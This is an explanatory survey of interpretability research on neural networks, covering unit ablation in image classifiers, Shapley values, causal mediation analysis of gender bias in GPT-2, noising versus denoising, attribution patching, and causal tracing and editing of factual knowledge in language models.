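Morcos and colleagues used three networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and one on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). They ablated units by setting their activity to zero, after finding that setting it to its average did more damage. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity for a class was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units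 did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that explaining networks through their highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image with learned filters), removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more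 than 10 points.

With 365 classes and only 200 test images in each, the worst-hit class would probably show a noticeable drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions in the layer's activity, each a mixture of many units. This caused smaller worst-case drops than removing individual units.

They also found that removing selective units did more damage to the class each one affected most. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes this relationship as significant but weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

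Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class approach to groups of units. In another place classifier, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts, and then removed the units in groups:

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy, ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
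|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Those 20 units were almost necessary and almost sufficient for recognising ski resorts, and hardly mattered for anything else. The pattern was similar across the other classes. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on one set of images and tested them on another, so selection can't explain the result. However, they ranked the units by how much damage ablating them did, so the experiment doesn't show that recording activity could have identified the same units.

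Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs selective units. They trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. On CIFAR-10 they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. The selectivity had not moved into combinations of units. A network can therefore learn the task without selective units, but one that has learned to use them may still depend on them.

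Later work suggests that the answer also depends on the layer and the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer ImageNet classifier as it learned. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell. Ablating selective units in these layers did the most damage early in training, but at every stage it did less than ablating random ones. In the last group of layers, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training. Penalising selectivity harmed learning when the penalty applied from the start, but made little difference when it began at the fifth pass. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain in the earlier layers as vestiges of early training.

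### What the Shapley value costs and what it averages

Most of these classifier experiments removed units one at a time or in order of the damage each caused when removed alone, which can miss units that stand in for one another. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the top 10 cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. For four individual classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more effectively than removing filters ranked by the size of their response or by the damage from removing each one alone.

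An exact calculation requires the output for every subset of units, and 36 units have about 69 billion subsets. Researchers therefore sample the orders. Even with sampling, Dixit and colleagues needed just under nine days on one graphics processor to cover 1,000 orders for the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Their units were the model's 256 "experts", which are large blocks, only a few of which run on each token. An expert is much coarser than a neuron, so this is still far from a neuron-by-neuron account of a language model.

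The values also depend on the chosen measure. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3 by how much they helped an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to an image. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking by contribution to accuracy.

Another problem is that most of the average comes from badly damaged networks. When units are restored in random order, each unit is equally likely to return at any position. In a network of 36 units, the case where the other 35 are all working therefore gets only 1/36 of the weight, and half the weight goes to cases where at most 17 of them are working. The intact network never runs in these states. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance was negligible when few filters remained, so they treated the contributions there as zero to save time.

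Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It played modestly, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 alone made little difference, yet it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Nearly all of that value must therefore come from networks in which at least one other neuron had also been removed.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action" and had an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting only that connection did more damage than any other single removal, because the neuron became overactive and the player froze. Removing the whole neuron eliminated the option of doing nothing, so the player kept moving. Cutting the self-inhibition together with an input that excited the neuron also restored performance. Removing neurons one at a time had not revealed this mechanism. The Shapley values identified the right neuron but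 not its role, which Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out by recording a few units' activity after cutting the connection.

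## Gender bias in GPT-2: dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts

Unlike the Shapley value, causal mediation analysis keeps the network whole and compares its behaviour on two inputs. Statisticians developed it to measure how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a contraceptive pill that researchers suspected of causing blood clots. The pill could also lower the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes them. Comparing women who did and didn't take the pill would show only the two effects combined.

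Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with attention heads and neurons as the mediators. They mainly studied GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its basic operation became activation patching.

### Nurses, farmers and pronouns

Vig and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias was a ratio:

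y = probability of the pronoun against the stereotype / probability of the pronoun that fits it

In their worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent and raised y to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in y, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, using "woman" to replace professions with a male stereotype. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

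These totals mix what the model has learned about nurses with what it has learned about the word "man", so they don't measure bias alone. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 on the original prompt, but "man" should still lead to "he", so its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences from the Winobias data set. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The edit changes "she" to "he". After dropping the examples with negative effects and the weakest quarter of the rest, they found an average total effect of 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL. Without this filter, the figures were about 0.12 and 0.66.

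### The formulas

Let Y(i, j) be the output when the network runs on input i but the mediator has the activity it would have on input j. Input 0 is the baseline and input 1 is the treatment. Vig and colleagues used the original prompt as the baseline and the edited one as the treatment. In most later patching studies, the baseline is the corrupted prompt and the treatment is the clean one.

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
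|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | The input, and the mediator with it |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | The input, while the mediator keeps its baseline activity |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | The mediator, while everything else runs on the baseline |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | The mediator, while everything else runs on the treatment |

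Vig and colleagues divided each difference by Y(0, 0) to make the effects proportional.

In medicine, nobody can observe all these quantities in one patient. Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin then affects the disease. To find the pure indirect effect, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give the patient exactly as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it. The doctor can't know that amount without giving the patient the drug, and after that can no longer observe the same patient untreated. This problem doesn't arise with a network, because researchers can run it on the same prompt any number of times.

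The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), and Vig and colleagues follow him. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the first quantity the "pure natural indirect effect" and the second the "total natural indirect effect". The table uses VanderWeele's terminology, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

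The pure direct effect is also easy to confuse with a component's direct contribution. The pure direct effect is the input's effect on the output through every route except the one through the mediator. If the mediator is a head in layer 5, the pure direct effect includes whatever the other heads and the MLPs do in response to the new input. A change in the head's own direct contribution is part of the indirect effect through the head.

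Both differ from a third quantity, the controlled direct effect, which is measured with the mediator fixed at the same value on both inputs. Pearl imagines a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The pure direct effect of the drug is zero, because the patient's baseline dose of aspirin is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the doctor fixes the dose at two tablets. A researcher who sets a head to its average activity on both prompts and compares the outputs measures a controlled direct effect, and the result may depend on the value chosen.

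### What Vig and colleagues found

For each head, Vig and colleagues ran the "she" prompt but gave the head the attention weights it would have had on the "he" prompt. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had little effect. They then built up a group of heads, each time adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net total.

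The three heads with the largest effects attended to different parts of the sentence. On one example, the first attended from the pronoun to the candidate who fitted the stereotype, the second to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate. Their effects were fairly independent. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent.

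The results for neurons were very different. Vig and colleagues used "neuron" to mean one number in the model's running representation of the profession word at a given layer, rather than a unit inside an MLP. Changing about 4 per cent of these neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of those came from the word embedding and the first layer. But the separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically.

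Some of this synergy may come from the measure. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.454 to the logit difference between "he" and "she", regardless of what the others do. Each one alone multiplies the ratio by 1.57, an effect of 0.57, and the ten separate effects sum to 5.7. Together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 94, an effect of 93, even though they don't interact in the logits. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

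How concentrated the effect was in a few components also depended on the concept. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly across the layers. They took this as a sign that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

They were surprised to find that, on Winobias, the total effect was close to the sum of the pure direct and pure indirect effects, which is guaranteed in a linear system but not in a network with many nonlinear functions. They proved that the sum is exact if changing the mediator has the same effect whichever input the rest of the network is processing, meaning that the pure and natural indirect effects are equal. These two effects were roughly equal for the heads of GPT-2 small. A straight line relating them across heads and examples had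 a slope of 1.04 and accounted for 78 per cent of the variance.

### Why noising and denoising give different answers

The equality fails in many other cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two indirect effects is an interaction:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Denoising measures Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the pure indirect effect, and noising measures Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the natural indirect effect. Substituting the formulas gives

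natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

We can calculate each term for the toy network with output min(3, a + b), where either unit alone can produce the full output of 3, and for a network with output min(a, b), where both units are needed. In both networks, a and b are 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and a is the mediator.

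| | min(3, a + b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1), clean run | 3 | 3 |
| Y(1, 0), a corrupted in the clean run | 3 | 0 |
| Y(0, 1), a restored in the corrupted run | 3 | 0 |
| Y(0, 0), corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 3 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect (noising) | 0 | 3 |
| Interaction | −3 | +3 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag's pairwise calculation also gave interactions of −3 for units that can replace each other and +3 for units that work only together.

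In the min(a, b) network, the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, so the interaction accounts for all of the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two act together against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone, but the treatment works because taking the drug also activates the protein.

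Each method misses components that the other finds, so it would be a mistake to treat either indirect effect as the true one or to treat the interaction as an error to remove. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that epidemiologists often dismiss this kind of interaction as a nuisance when it could be clinically informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in networks and recommend measuring them. This requires two patched runs per component instead of one, plus two unpatched runs that all components share.

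### Bypasses and curvature

An interaction can arise only if the input can affect the output by a route that avoids the mediator. A transformer always has such a route, because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer, as well as the output of the patched head. Patching a head changes only what that head adds to the stream. Later layers then process a mixture of clean and corrupted information, and their response to the mixture may not equal the sum of their responses to the parts.

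Suppose the stream is a single number z = m + b, where m comes from the mediator and b from the bypass, and the later layers compute z². Both m and b are 0 on the corrupted input. On the clean input, m is 2 and b is 3. The four runs give 25 (both clean), 9 (only b clean), 4 (only m clean) and 0 (both corrupted), so the interaction is 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. This equals the change in m times the change in b times the second derivative of z², which is 2. Halving both changes would quarter the interaction. If the later layers instead computed the linear function 5z, the four runs would give 25, 15, 10 and 0, and the interaction would be zero.

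Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for a stream with many dimensions:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the mediator's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction can therefore be large when the two inputs produce very different activity or when the later computation is strongly curved. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activity of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

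Their comparison of the noising and denoising rankings, mentioned earlier, covered these tasks and models among others:

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name | The same names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Prompts based on Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
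| Completing a range of years with a later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing the right name | Different names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Choosing the right name | Different names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Comparing the two versions of the name task is most informative, because the model and the behaviour are the same and only the corrupted prompt differs. The correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 with the different names, and the interaction also causes one method or the other to miss certain attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to how similar the paired prompts are in meaning, which would also explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction when they changed only "she" to "he". The number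 of changed words is a poor guide to the amount of interaction, though, since the task with years changes only two digits and its correlations are among the lowest.

Interaction is rare in some of the artificial models that researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. It keeps each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and the effects of different variables usually add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method that works well on them may fail on a trained language model.

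Components can also interact when researchers patch several at once. In the task with years, ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the single ablations understated the pair's combined effect.

### Attribution patching: a shortcut

Even single patches soon become too expensive for large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activities to patch, if each neuron counts separately at each position. A faster method is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a way to estimate the result of every patch without performing it:

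estimated effect = (replacement activity − current activity) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the output score would change if each number in the component's activity changed slightly. A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components. The researcher needs only one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many components there are. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

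The method assumes that the output changes along a straight line between the current activity and its replacement, so it works best for small changes. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that its estimates agreed well with real patching for the outputs of single heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The residual stream estimates are poor partly because a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size. This makes the gradient zero for any change that only lengthens or shortens the stream, and a large patch can fall partly in that direction.

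Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero. The first is saturation, which happens when attention weights level off near 0 or 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. Suppose a weight follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and a patch moves x from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at x = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

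The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can wrongly cancel out in the estimate. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later components, so its real effect is 1. If the linear approximation gives −5 instead of −4 for the indirect effect, the estimated total is zero. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer so that it can't contribute to the cancellation. They then average the absolute values of the estimates.

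Kramár and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia family of language models, with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less computation than the other methods they compared, and the two corrections usually improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated prompts. They did not check how closely the estimated sizes matched the real ones, since they intended the estimates only as a first filter. A researcher sorts the components by estimated effect and then actually patches the top ones. This reveals which of those effects were overestimated, but a component whose effect was underestimated may never be patched. To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

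Correcting the approximation does not remove the problem of redundancy, because Kramár and colleagues measured accuracy against noising. In the min(3, a + b) network, the gradient at the clean input is zero for both a and b, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for each, as noising each one alone would. The estimate for patching both together is also zero, but the real effect is 3.

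## Factual recall: tracing a fact to a layer and testing the location by editing

Researchers soon used causal mediation analysis to look for where a language model stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of GPT-2 XL supply "Seattle" when the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". They used a form of denoising that they called causal tracing, then tested the location it gave them by rewriting weights there. The test seemed to confirm the location, but a year later other researchers found that rewriting worked almost as well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

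### Causal tracing on one sentence

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar sentence, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The figures come from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing the sentence takes four steps.

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activity at every token and layer. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 per cent.
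2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the four tokens that make up "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1 per cent.
3. Run the model with the noise once more, but overwrite the residual stream at one token and one layer with its saved clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual, and note the probability of "Seattle".
4. Repeat step 3 for every combination of token and layer. The sentence has 9 tokens, so GPT-J needs 252 runs.

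The state's pure indirect effect is the gain in probability over step 2, the noisy-prompt baseline. If restoring one state raised the probability to 60 per cent, that state's indirect effect would be 59.9 percentage points, out of a total effect of 92.2.

Meng and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, because weaker noise left too small a gap between the clean and noisy runs. They used ten different draws of noise for each sentence.

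### The average over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state could recover almost half of this. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, numbered here from 0:

| Activity restored | Position | Layer with the largest effect | Average gain (percentage points) |
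|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

The strong effect at the end of the subject was a new finding. It occurs many layers earlier than the effect at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model has to produce its answer there.

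The first row can't show which layer retrieves the fact, because the stream at layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have written at that position. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. The resulting location is coarse, since ten layers are about a fifth of the network.

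They also restored the stream at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their noisy values, so that the MLPs could not respond to the restored state. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it at higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding the attention outputs to their noisy values instead produced no such change. This suggests that the middle MLPs turn information about the subject into information about the answer, and that they have done so before the higher layers.

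From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and adds properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact.

Some cases differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

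### Writing a new fact into one layer

Tracing changes activity during a single run. To test whether the MLP weights store the fact, Meng and colleagues changed the weights with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The last step of an MLP multiplies its neurons' activities by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a lookup table. The pattern of neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" is the key k, and the vector that the MLP adds to the stream is the value, Wk. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first searches for a value v that would produce the answer "Paris". It then edits W so that Wk = v, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

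When GPT-2 XL was edited to hold 7,500 false facts, it preferred the new answer to the old one for every original prompt and for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the true answer in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best to new wordings at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in the middle layers store the facts.

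### Tracing does not predict where editing works

Average tracing effect and average editing success can peak in the same layers even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any individual fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and a related method normally edit.

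They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

If the location matters, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 (−0.13), and correlations near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite score, the tracing effect alone for 1.6 per cent, and the two together for 94.8 per cent.

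These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the failures at layer 28. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these high scores. When they scored the edits on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this by just 2.4 points. They found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second data set, and when they located facts by zeroing activity instead of restoring it. Limiting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers made no difference either.

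Because inserting a falsehood might be the wrong test, Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to the one the model gave under noise. Tracing still added almost nothing to the explained variance. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself, but it added at most 3.2 points even then.

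### Whether tracing and editing answer different questions

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model's activity carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change of weights can best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. The two places can differ because every layer adds to the same stream. Suppose layers 5 to 8 each add 2 to the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris", for a total difference of 8. An edit that makes layer 20 subtract 20 from this difference will change the answer to "Paris", even though layer 20 played no part in recalling the original fact.

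I find no flaw in this reply as a defence of tracing, but it removes the support that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME. If an edit can succeed at a layer where the model did not store the fact, ROME's success at layer 18 is not evidence that the fact was stored there. The claim about storage then depends on the tracing and blocking experiments, which changed the model's activity, not its weights.

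The erasure result can be explained in the same way, although deleting a fact would seem to require knowing where it is. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as erased when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. An edit can lower that probability by adding a signal against "Seattle" in some other layer, leaving the stored fact intact. Testing erasure therefore requires checking what remains inside the model as well as its answers.

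### How the measured location depends on the method

The tracing results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise to the subject with swapping its tokens for those of another subject, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The effect of the MLPs at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with swapped tokens. The highest value was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped tokens.

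Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes activity outside its range in training, making later layers respond abnormally. They recommend swapping tokens instead where possible, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did.

They also compared two ways of scoring the output. For each, they divided the summed effect at the last subject token by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens:

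| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped tokens | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In the same model and on the same facts, swapping tokens and measuring probability makes the last subject token appear far more important than the middle ones, while adding noise and measuring the logit difference makes the middle tokens appear more important.

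Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. Like Meng and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured effects on probability. They compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLPs together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The extra effect may arise because restoring a group stops corrupted information from entering between its layers. Because it comes from restoring the layers together, it can't be assigned to the layer at the group's centre.

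### Choosing the replacement that does least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to remove one of these arbitrary choices, the replacement value. They distinguish two ways replacing a component's activity can damage the output: deletion, which removes information that later layers need, and spoofing, which supplies false information. If a researcher replaces activity about the Space Needle with activity about the Louvre, later layers lose the right landmark and receive a wrong one.

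To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the activity with the constant that harms the model least on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with the component set to a and the original output

They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the current prompt can give a lower average loss. Resample ablation, for example, has an average loss equal to the average of the losses from many fixed replacements, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

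When GPT-2 small had to choose the right name, optimal ablation of the median component had 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the effect of resample ablation. Most of the damage in the older measurements therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information about the prompt.

Optimal ablation can miss a component that does the same essential thing on every prompt in the task, because the fitted constant can reproduce what the component does. The measured effect is then zero. The method measures only how much the model's performance depends on the component's output varying with the prompt.

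Li and Janson also used a fitted constant instead of noise to hide the subject in causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 per cent for any five attention layers with noise. For groups centred on layers 15–23, average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent with noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant. The low figure is more informative than the high peak because they fitted the constant separately for each group of layers to make the restored run do as well as possible, which tends to favour high scores. Both results concern attention at the end of the prompt, so they locate the late site that Meng and colleagues found more precisely and don't contradict the claim about middle MLPs at the subject.

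### Retests in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing in other families of models, testing 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA models they describe in detail, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect, broadly as in the original study. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, the large effects came from early attention layers instead.

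However, when Choe and colleagues restored the stream but held those attention layers to their corrupted values, the effect hardly fell. They conclude that this intervention was too weak, and point to a third experiment in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In that experiment, removing attention reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions more than removing MLPs did. Redundancy could also explain the disagreement, since a layer can be enough to restore an answer without being necessary for it. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model trained further on DeepSeek's outputs, so the two are not independent cases. All four models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but they differ in training data as well as design, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

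The broad two-site pattern also appears in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it in all four models it traced, with MLPs dominant at the last subject token and attention at the answer position.

The exact layer is much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples are not a systematic survey, but they show why the peak for one prompt is a poor guide to which layer to edit. The peak also depends on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level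 Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, effects peaked in earlier layers for a rule's formula or description than for instances of the rule.

### From overwriting facts to erasing them

Unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, is a stricter test of location than editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that researchers should target the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the later components that extract it for the answer. If the fact still enters the residual stream, an attacker may find another way to extract it.

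Evidence is mixed on whether locating knowledge in a model helps to remove it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that successful unlearning did not depend on changing the parameters that localisation methods had picked out. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that process both images and text. It combined causal tracing with tests on the weights, and found that the MLP layers it selected were important for making a model forget one person without harming the rest of its knowledge.

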